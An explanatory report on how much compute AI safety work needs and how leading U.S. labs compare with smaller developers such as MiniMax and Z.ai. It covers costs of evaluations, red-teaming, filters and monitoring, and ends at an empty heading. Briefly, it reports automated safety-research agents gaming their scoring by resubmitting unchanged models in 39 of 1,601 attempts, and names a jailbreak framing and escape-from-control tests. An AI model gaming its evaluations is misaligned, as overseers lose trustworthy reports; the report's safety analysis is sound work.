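# Compute for AI safety: the gap between leading U.S. labs and developers with fewer resources

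## How an AI developer uses compute, and what counts as safety work

Compute is the computing power that a company uses to train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It requires specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to power them. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, also need compute for safety work, which is the training, testing and research intended to keep their models from doing harm. Safety work uses the same chips as developing new models and serving paying customers, so compute used for one is unavailable for the others.

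The leading U.S. labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have more than ten times as much compute as some of their rivals. Less-resourced developers, such as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, are companies or institutes that build general-purpose models with roughly a tenth of a leading lab's compute or less. Developers also differ in their safety share, the fraction of compute, money or staff they assign to safety work. Safety work can run short of chips either because a developer has little compute in total or because it assigns a small share of its compute to safety.

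### Units of compute

The smallest unit of compute is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI computing, estimated that OpenAI used between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4o (10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros).

Operations measure work done, whereas analysts measure capacity by counting chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, comes to about two thirds of an H100. By this measure, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million, and rented nearly all of them. OpenAI had disclosed only the electrical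 power of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts, so Epoch AI inferred the likely mix of chips from Nvidia's sales.

Money is the third measure, and the one that appears in company accounts. Operations convert into dollars as follows:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. An H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 25% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ operations on H100s needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. The same run costs $12 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, and $56 million at 15% and $3. All of these values are plausible, which is why dollar estimates of training runs have wide margins of error.

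### Customers, experiments and final training runs

A developer uses compute in three main ways. It runs finished models that answer customers' questions or write code for them, which is called inference. It runs experiments, which include small-scale trial runs, testing new ideas, generating artificial training data, and training models that it never releases. It also does final training runs, which produce the models it releases. The compute used for experiments and final training runs is called research and development (R&D) compute.

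Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), written for Epoch AI, tests outsiders' common assumption that a model's cost is the cost of its final training run. It covers the three developers with usable data.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share in final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
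| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending, so their R&D totals come from the companies themselves. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs by estimating the operations used to train each released model and converting them into dollars with the formula above. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any unknown operation counts. They also matched each period of spending to models released about three months later, because developers pay for training before they release a model.

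The OpenAI total is less certain. Epoch AI took it from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of that year is a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. If it had assumed three, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share about 8%. The cost of the final runs is uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The cost is $130 million at the low ends of those ranges with a price of $1.50 per H100 per hour, and $1.2 billion at the high ends with a price of $3.

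MiniMax's share is higher largely because of one family of video models, Hailuo. Without Hailuo, the share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. Epoch AI gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $141 million for the last quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025, but elsewhere gives $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025 alone. Z.ai's figure covers fees to outside computing providers but omits hardware the company owns.

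None of this changes the main finding that most R&D compute goes to something other than final training runs, both at a company spending billions and at companies spending a few hundred million. The differences between the three companies are less certain. Denain and Wu expected a developer behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since it can copy what has worked for others, partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion from three cases. The table also measures spending, and chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

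The OpenAI row is already out of date. TechSpot reported that the company's total R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. The split between R&D and serving customers also changes. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, compared with the $5 billion for R&D, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows the two as roughly equal for 2025. More recent figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its planned share sale. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, used the prospectus to calculate that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models took at least $5.93 billion. Anthropic described its compute as "a single, shared resource across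 all workloads" and did not disclose how it decides the split.

The smaller companies spend most of their compute budget on R&D. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters. A developer in Z.ai's position could free very little compute for safety by serving its customers less. Unless it raised more money, almost all extra safety compute would have to come out of its work on new models.

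### Five kinds of safety work

Safety training changes the model itself, teaching it to refuse harmful requests, follow instructions and behave as intended. For example, the developer gives the model many differently worded requests for bomb-making instructions and rewards it for refusing.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a model without changing it, to measure whether the model could carry out or seriously help with a cyber attack, weapons development or an escape from human control. A tester might put the model in an isolated copy of a company's network and record whether it breaks into the main server. In red-teaming, testers play malicious users and look for ways round the safeguards, for instance by asking the model to write a forbidden recipe as dialogue in a novel. Many developers publish a summary of their tests in a system card, a report on a model's risks and safeguards.

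Monitoring begins once the model is in use. A second, smaller model might read each conversation and alert staff when a user appears to be building malware. This works only on machines the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot monitor those copies.

Safety research is the search for new methods. One branch is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model gives an answer that contradicts information available to it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of limits on AI development, also counts testing and evaluation as safety research. The narrower meaning is more useful for comparing developers, because inventing a test and running it on one more model are separate expenses,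 and a developer can run a test it did not invent.

These activities fall under different categories in the accounts. Denain and Wu count post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour, as part of the final run, so that category includes the safety training of a released model. Evaluations, red-teaming and safety research fall under the rest of R&D, alongside experiments meant only to make models stronger. Monitoring happens while the model serves customers, and a developer may well record it as a cost of serving them. None of the breakdowns above lists safety separately, and doing so would first require deciding what to count.

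### Why the boundary is disputed

Training on human preferences is the hardest case to classify. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher on those predictions. The people comparing answers may mark one down because it explains how to poison a neighbour, or because it is rambling, rude or beside the point. Both kinds of judgement enter the same data and the same training run, which makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

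Suppose a developer spends $100 million on compute, including $2 million on dangerous-capability evaluations and $8 million on preference training. It could honestly report a safety share of 2% if it counts preference training as product development, or 10% if it counts that training as safety work.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on who should give up compute for safety, notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research (work that makes models more able) and that genuine safety research can advance capability. A method that checks a model's reasoning for signs of deception, for instance, may also catch ordinary errors in arithmetic, and customers will pay for a model that makes fewer of those. Outside observers can detect large concentrations of chips, and a cloud provider can see whether a customer's workload is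 training or inference, but the purpose of an experiment is much harder to see from outside.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested minimum shares of compute for frontier companies, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Gan observes that a regulator would have to know how a company classifies its compute to enforce such a rule. A company that fell short could comply by reclassifying a few projects, without running any new experiments. Requiring publication would let outsiders inspect the research, but a paper is poor evidence of how much compute the work used.

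Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is easier to classify as safety work, because few customers would pay more for a model that had been tested this way. This suggests two ways to count safety work. A narrow count includes only work that a developer would drop if it cared only about sales, while a broad count includes everything that makes the model safer. Most preference training would enter only the broad count. The narrow count is imperfect, since a developer might run tests to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, which also affect sales. The share of compute that a developer reports spending on safety means little unless the developer states which count it used, and two developers' shares are comparable only if both used the same one.

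### Share and amount

Even with a perfect measure of the share of compute a developer devotes to safety, we would also need to know its total compute to tell how much safety work it can do. For example, a lab that spends $1 billion on compute and devotes 2% of it to safety spends $20 million on safety compute. A developer that spends $100 million on compute would have to devote 20% to match that amount, leaving far less for everything else. At a 2% share, it would spend $2 million on safety compute. These shares are illustrations, not estimates for any company.

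When a developer's total compute grows, the amount it uses for safety can rise even if safety's share stays constant or falls. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share for safety amounts to twice as much compute after half a year. The 5% is an assumption, as are the accompanying shares of 50% for capability research and 45% for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. A lab growing at that pace could halve its safety share over the year and still double its safety compute.

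Which measure matters more depends on what safety work requires. In Gan's model, capability advances with the amount of compute spent on capability research, but safety knowledge grows with the share of compute spent on safety research. A lab that doubles its compute and keeps its share constant therefore learns no faster about safety at a given level of capability, and the developer with the 20% share learns faster than the lab with 2%. This assumption may not hold, because an experiment that needs a thousand chips needs that many regardless of how large the company's fleet is. The two developers in the example can run the same experiments of this kind, and the smaller one gets no extra benefit from its higher share.

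## What safety work costs, and which costs grow with the model

Some safety costs are fixed, meaning they are the same for every developer that does the work. If testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes ten biologists six months, it takes that whether the company has 2,000 chips or two million. Other costs are proportional, meaning they grow with the compute they cover. For example, a monitor that reads everything a model writes has ten times as much to read when the model writes ten times as much. Fixed costs take a larger share of a small budget, while a proportional cost takes the same share from every developer.

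Developers rarely publish what they spend on safety work. The available figures cover single activities, and some rest on outsiders' assumptions.

### Safety training

Safety training requires examples of good and bad behaviour, and compute to train the model on them. The cost of the examples is mostly fixed, because a person needs about as long to compare two answers from a small model as two from a large one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that Meta gathered more than 1.4 million human comparisons between answers for Llama 2-Chat (2023), and that Tülu 3 (2024), an open-weight model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

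Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much compute to learn from the same examples. The compute for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, also grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Safety training therefore takes a shrinking fraction of the total if developers add pretraining text faster than safety examples. If the 300,000 pairs hold 1,000 tokens each, or 300 million in all, pretraining on 10 trillion tokens would take about 33,000 times as much compute as training on the pairs.

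That ratio understates the compute that safety training takes. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and receives a reward for the good ones. Chips run less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is learning from existing text, so Denain and Wu assumed a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning. Public compute figures for the safety training of recent models are scarce.

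### Evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation is mostly a fixed cost. However many chips a developer owns, it has to design the test, run it and hire specialists to judge the results. Scott Alexander estimated in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that OpenAI might spend $25 million to replicate their work, because large companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits.

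Red-teaming takes many hours of skilled work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a set of filters at Anthropic. Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers $150 an hour for other work, and at that rate 1,700 hours would cost $255,000. Anthropic ran its red-teaming as a bounty programme, so it may have paid a quite different amount.

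Human trials, which compare people working with and without a model's help, also cost the same no matter who made the model. In a hypothetical trial, paying 100 participants $50 an hour for 20 hours each would cost $100,000 in wages alone.

Compute makes up a larger share of testing costs when testers give a model long tasks to do as an agent, using tools and taking many steps on its own. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only during work lasting days, and that testers will need many long runs to observe them reliably. Rarer failures require more runs. If a model misbehaves in a fraction r of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/r runs, or 3,000 runs for a failure that occurs once in a thousand.

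The agents in Chen and colleagues' study cost roughly $4 an hour to run. At that price, 3,000 one-hour runs cost $12,000, and 3,000 three-day runs cost $864,000.

Testing costs more for more capable models because they can attempt longer tasks. The cost does not depend on the developer's budget. A developer with fewer resources can skip some of the longest tests if its model is far behind the frontier, but it needs the same tests as a leading lab once its model catches up.

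### Safeguards on models in use

Filters that screen a model's conversations are a proportional cost, because they run on every exchange. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first version added 23% to the compute needed to run the model it guarded. It also refused 0.38% of customers' requests, and refusing harmless requests makes the model less useful to customers.

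The successor uses much less compute. Cunningham and colleagues first built a more robust filter that used about 50% more compute than the original system. They then added a small first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive second stage. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this cut compute use by a factor of 5.4. Detectors that reuse the guarded model's calculations cut it by a further factor of 8. The final system therefore uses 1.5 ÷ 5.4 ÷ 8, or about 3.5%, of the original's compute. If the original overhead was 23%, the new one is roughly 0.8%. The comparison is inexact because the systems guarded different models. The refusal rate fell to 0.05%.

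Designing the cheaper system was itself a fixed cost, so a developer with many customers has far more reason to pay engineers to make its safeguards efficient. Epoch AI inferred from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. If the filters covered all of that, cutting their overhead from 23% to 0.8% would save about $600 million a year. The same cut would save MiniMax about $8 million on the $38 million it spent on inference in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai about $2 million on the $9 million it spent in half a year.

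### Monitoring during development

Developers also monitor models they are still training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, though the share varies substantially between workloads. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as one it calls Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released, it requires monitoring of all tool use.

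The 20% applies only to the monitored work, so it is not the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to safety. A spokesperson described it as a cost of internal research that OpenAI would not pass on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors. Monitoring would use 2% of the research budget if the monitored inference takes up a tenth of that budget, and 10% if it takes up half.

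The percentage may also fall as the system matures, as it did for Anthropic's filters. Other costs of the same effort have no published figure. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" from moving its research onto more secure systems.

### Safety cost as a share of the research budget

A simple formula combines the two kinds of cost. Let F be a developer's fixed safety costs in a year, C its research budget, and p its proportional costs as a fraction of that budget. Then:

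safety share = (F + p × C) ÷ C = F/C + p

As C grows, F/C shrinks towards zero and the safety share approaches p. For a developer with a small C, the safety share is the same p plus a much larger F/C.

Alexander's $25 million can serve as F. The table below uses Epoch AI's figures for research compute as C, including the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models in 2025. The value of p is unknown, so the table shows 2% and 10%, which is what p would be if OpenAI's overhead applied to a tenth or to half of the research budget.

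| Developer | Research budget (C) | F/C | Safety share if p = 2% | Safety share if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| Anthropic (2025) | $4.1 billion | 0.6% | 2.6% | 10.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 11.6% | 13.6% | 21.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 17.7% | 19.7% | 27.7% |

The same $25 million testing programme takes 35 times as large a share of MiniMax's budget as of OpenAI's. Monitoring is the larger expense for the leading labs. If monitoring takes 2% of a developer's budget, OpenAI would spend $100 million on it and MiniMax less than $3 million. The two expenses are equal when the budget is F/p, where F is the cost of testing and p is the share of the budget spent on monitoring. That budget is $1.25 billion if p is 2% and $250 million if p is 10%. Z.ai and MiniMax are below both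 levels, so reducing the cost of testing would help them more than reducing the share spent on monitoring.

Alexander assumed the $25 million figure "for the sake of argument", basing it on his own estimates of two nonprofits' whole budgets. Those budgets may cover research and tests of several companies' models, so a developer that tests only its own models could spend less.

Much of the $25 million would also go to staff, whereas C includes only compute. If $5 million went to compute, the programme would use 0.1% of OpenAI's research compute, 2.3% of Z.ai's and 3.5% of MiniMax's. The developer would still have to fund the remaining $20 million, which may be harder for a small company.

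The periods also differ, and OpenAI's budget has grown since 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If half of that goes to research, the same tests would cost 0.1% of the research budget. Z.ai's percentage is somewhat too high because its figure for C omits the hardware Z.ai owns.

These corrections change the percentages much more than they change the comparison. If F is the same for two developers, the ratio of their F/C values depends only on the ratio of their budgets. The comparison fails if F differs, for instance because the smaller developer pays lower salaries or runs fewer tests.

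### Whether safety rules would add only 1–2%

Alexander used his $25 million figure for testing to argue that safety laws would barely slow American companies in competition with China. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. AI lab employees told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs overall. He guessed that later demands, such as outside audits and verifying where chips are, might add another 1%. At a combined 2%, a tenfold American advantage in compute would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

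The percentage depends on what "training costs" includes. Alexander's range for one model is as large as OpenAI's planned spending on all compute in 2026. In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs cost about $480 million, so another $25 million would have added 5% to their cost, or 0.5% to the whole research budget. For a leading lab, 1–2% of research spending is a reasonable estimate.

That figure is far too low for a small developer that runs the same tests. Final training runs cost Z.ai about $27 million and MiniMax about $32 million over the periods in the table, so a $25 million testing programme would nearly double the cost of producing their released models. It would take 12% of Z.ai's whole research budget and 18% of MiniMax's, not counting complexity and delay. If those raised the cost tenfold for every developer, to $250 million, it would exceed either company's entire research budget.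 An increase that large is unlikely for a small company, because it has fewer chips waiting during a delay and fewer teams to coordinate.

The tests would also widen the research compute gap if each company used part of its research compute budget to run them. OpenAI's budget was 23 times Z.ai's before the tests and would be 26 times after them. The ratio of OpenAI's budget to MiniMax's would rise from 35 to 43.

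The effect on the pace of development is smaller than the effect on the budget. In Gan's model of how a lab divides its compute, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it, so halving the compute cuts the pace by 29%. Under that assumption, paying for the tests would slow Z.ai by 6%, MiniMax by 9% and OpenAI by 0.25%.

This is consistent with Alexander's conclusion about the leading labs, and he describes the main disclosure requirements as applying to the biggest companies. But his percentage doesn't show that the same rules would be cheap for everyone. A law that exempts small developers spares them the cost but leaves their models untested unless someone else pays for the testing.

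### Diminishing returns to safety compute

A developer with a tenth of the safety compute may learn more than a tenth as much. Researchers tend to run the most informative experiments first, and some lessons need little compute at all. Gan expresses this with a learning function in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*:

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ) × (s/s₀)^α

Here s is the share of a lab's compute that goes to safety research, s₀ is the usual share, and y is the lab's speed of learning relative to a lab at the usual share. ψ is the part of learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab learns from studying models already in use. α determines how strongly the rest increases with compute, and a value below 1 means diminishing returns. Gan sets s₀ at 5% and both ψ and α at 0.5. With no safety compute, y is 0.5, and with all of a lab's compute in safety research, it is only 2.74.

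If the safety share is ten times smaller, at 0.5%, then:

y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √0.1 ≈ 0.66

So a tenfold gap in safety compute makes the larger spender learn about 1.5 times as fast.

Gan measures safety knowledge by how much it reduces the risk of losing control of later models. In his scenario, research at the usual share removes 8.3% of that risk in a month and 64% in a year. Research at a tenth of that share removes 49% in a year and takes about 18 months to reach 64%.

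Applying this calculation to two developers requires changing the model, because learning in it depends on the share of compute used for safety, not the amount. The calculation holds only if s/s₀ is redefined as the ratio between the two developers' amounts of safety compute. In the more general version in Gan's appendix, learning also rises as a lab's compute grows, but his main scenario omits this effect, and both versions describe a single lab.

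The parameters are also assumptions. Gan chose ψ, α and s₀ for illustration, and he fitted the 8.3% to judgments by the AI Futures Project, which put the risk of catastrophe at 75% without regulation and about 40% with it. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces that risk. The advantage from ten times as much safety compute varies widely with ψ and α:

| | α = 0.5 (diminishing returns) | α = 1 (no diminishing returns) |
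|---|---|---|
| ψ = 0.5 (half of learning needs no dedicated compute) | 1.5 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast |
| ψ = 0 (all learning needs dedicated compute) | 3.2 times as fast | 10 times as fast |

The choice of ψ matters most for a small developer. It may have fewer users and so learn less from the use of its own models, which would make ψ smaller than for a leading lab. But it can also read what other developers publish, which would make ψ larger.

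### Automated safety research

Salaries are a large part of the cost of safety research. A developer that uses AI agents as researchers pays for compute instead. To test how well such agents work, Chen and colleagues built automated researchers with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They asked the agents to reduce ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

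Five agents worked in parallel on each problem, training small open-weight models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method and wrote a short paper on it. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. After another AI model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a more recent Nvidia chip than the H100. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

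For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a safety test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.

They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, allowing each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also selected from roughly 150 using noisy scores, so its score is partly luck.

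At $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 that one human researcher costs for eight hours at $150 an hour. The ten main runs cost at most $9,600 in agents' fees, less than a hundredth of one percent of Z.ai's research budget. Across all its experiments, the study produced 1,601 methods. At half an hour each, training them would take about 800 chip-hours, or $3,200 at an assumed $4 per hour. These figures leave out the compute for scoring the methods and the salaries of the people who designed the system. Even so, at these prices automation lets a less-resourced developer buy research it could not afford to staff.

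The cost rises with the size of the model and the length of the experiment. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on each of two larger open-weight models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, which comes to about $8,000 in fees per model, excluding training.

They also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. An agent built on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The audit covered only the ten problems, so it does not show that 2,400 examples could replace the full training. The trial also required repeatedly training a frontier model, and few developers have one.

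Larger and longer experiments would favour the leading labs. Suppose that testing one method takes 1,000 chips for a day instead of one chip for half an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, each test would cost $48,000, and running 150 tests on each of ten problems would cost $72 million. That is a third of Z.ai's research budget and 1.4% of OpenAI's in 2024. OpenAI could afford to test every method, but Z.ai would have to choose a few. If agents do most of the research, the number of ideas a developer can test depends mainly on its chips, so developers with less compute would be able to do less safety research.

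The need for human judgement could limit this effect. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much safety research involves tasks with no clear measure of success. On such tasks, even agents that are not trying to deceive anyone could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The developer would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing problems with existing tests, but they still caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Where no reliable test exists, people have to check the work themselves, and extra chips do little to speed that up.

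## Why some developers have less compute

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates cover five leading developers, all of them American.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
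| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Meta and xAI are not among the developers with fewer resources. Even xAI had about 35% of OpenAI's compute, and Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

The estimates leave out Chinese developers, so comparisons with them have to use spending. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on training and inference. MiniMax spent $180 million in nine months and Z.ai $192 million in six, or about $620 million a year combined if their spending held steady. At those annual rates, Anthropic spent 18 times as much as Z.ai and 28 times as much as MiniMax. OpenAI's budget of roughly $17 billion was more than 40 times Z.ai's and about 70 times MiniMax's.

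Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a similar range at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. He said that U.S. labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

Alibaba is probably near the low end of that range. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a U.S. House committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of $163 billion each, or about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. All these companies also rent computing power to others, so this ratio is only a rough guide to the gap between their own AI teams.

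The gap between the U.S. and China is smaller than the gap between individual developers. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that Chinese companies would invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion for data centres in the U.S. The U.S. figure is about six times China's, but dozens of Chinese companies train their own models and share the national total.

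Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the gap between U.S. and Chinese labs had not changed much, and thought it unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. The leading labs are still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the roughly $6.8 billion it spent on training and inference in all of 2025.

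### U.S. export controls

The U.S. government restricts the export of advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. It introduced the main controls in October 2022 and extended them in 2023. Nvidia then sold China slower chips, the H800 and H20, which stayed under the limits. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips, mostly of these types, reached China legally in 2024. Smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of faster ones.

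U.S. rules on selling AI chips to China have changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the U.S. required a licence for Nvidia's H20, which froze Chinese orders, and in July Nvidia announced that it would receive licences. Late that year the U.S. approved sales of the faster H200, but the Chinese government reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases and use Chinese chips.

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, exporters will need a licence to supply any data centre, or group of linked data centres, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. At $2 per chip-hour, Z.ai's 2025 spending would have rented about 22,000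 H100s for a year, so 750 chips would have met about 3% of its needs.

Enforcement has been uneven. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's advanced B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom used. Data centre operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence after the new rule takes effect.

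Chan concluded that the controls had slowed Chinese AI development in the near term by making large amounts of compute harder to obtain. He also thought they had pushed China to build its own chip industry faster, which could weaken the controls' effect in the long run.

### Chinese chips and software

A Chinese developer that cannot get Nvidia chips can buy from Huawei or Cambricon. Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites from the market research firm IDC. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90%.

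The best Chinese chips are slower than Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 910C can theoretically perform about 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a third of the speed of Nvidia's B200. It also moves data between memory and processors at less than half the B200's rate. Price is less of a problem, since an earlier Huawei chip, the 910B, had about a third of the speed of Nvidia's H100 at about a third of its launch price.

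Supply is a bigger obstacle. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, but it cannot sell its best models to China. SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer, has to use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which produces more defects. Blablová and Rahman report that under half of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC in Taiwan. At half the yield, a factory needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips.

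Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024 and aimed for 400,000 chips of the 910 series in 2025. If all 400,000 had been the faster 910C, they would have equalled about 300,000 H100s in theoretical speed, roughly a sixth of the compute OpenAI alone was using at the end of that year. Production is growing, and Chan reports plans for 750,000 of Huawei's newer 950PR chips and 500,000 Cambricon chips in 2026.

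Software makes it hard to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Developers program Nvidia chips through CUDA, which Nvidia has refined since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019, and developers complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent engineers to large customers to help them convert their training code.

These weaknesses matter more for training, which can use thousands of linked chips for months, than for inference (running a trained model to answer customers' questions). Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) examined vacancies at six Chinese developers in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. Their best guess was that the companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pretraining large models. Z.ai did train an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips, but the model has only 16 billion parameters.

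Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), visited Chinese labs in spring 2026, including Z.ai, Moonshot, Meituan and Xiaomi. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he wrote that a shortage of Nvidia chips limited everyone's progress and that the labs would obviously buy more if they could. Researchers spoke well of Huawei's chips for inference. His account is based on conversations, many off the record, and contains no chip counts.

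Meituan, a food-delivery company, has since announced a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it says it trained entirely on Chinese processors, Fortune (2026) reported in July. If the claim is right, Chinese chips can now support large training runs, though that would not show how many chips the run needed or what it cost.

### Revenue and capital

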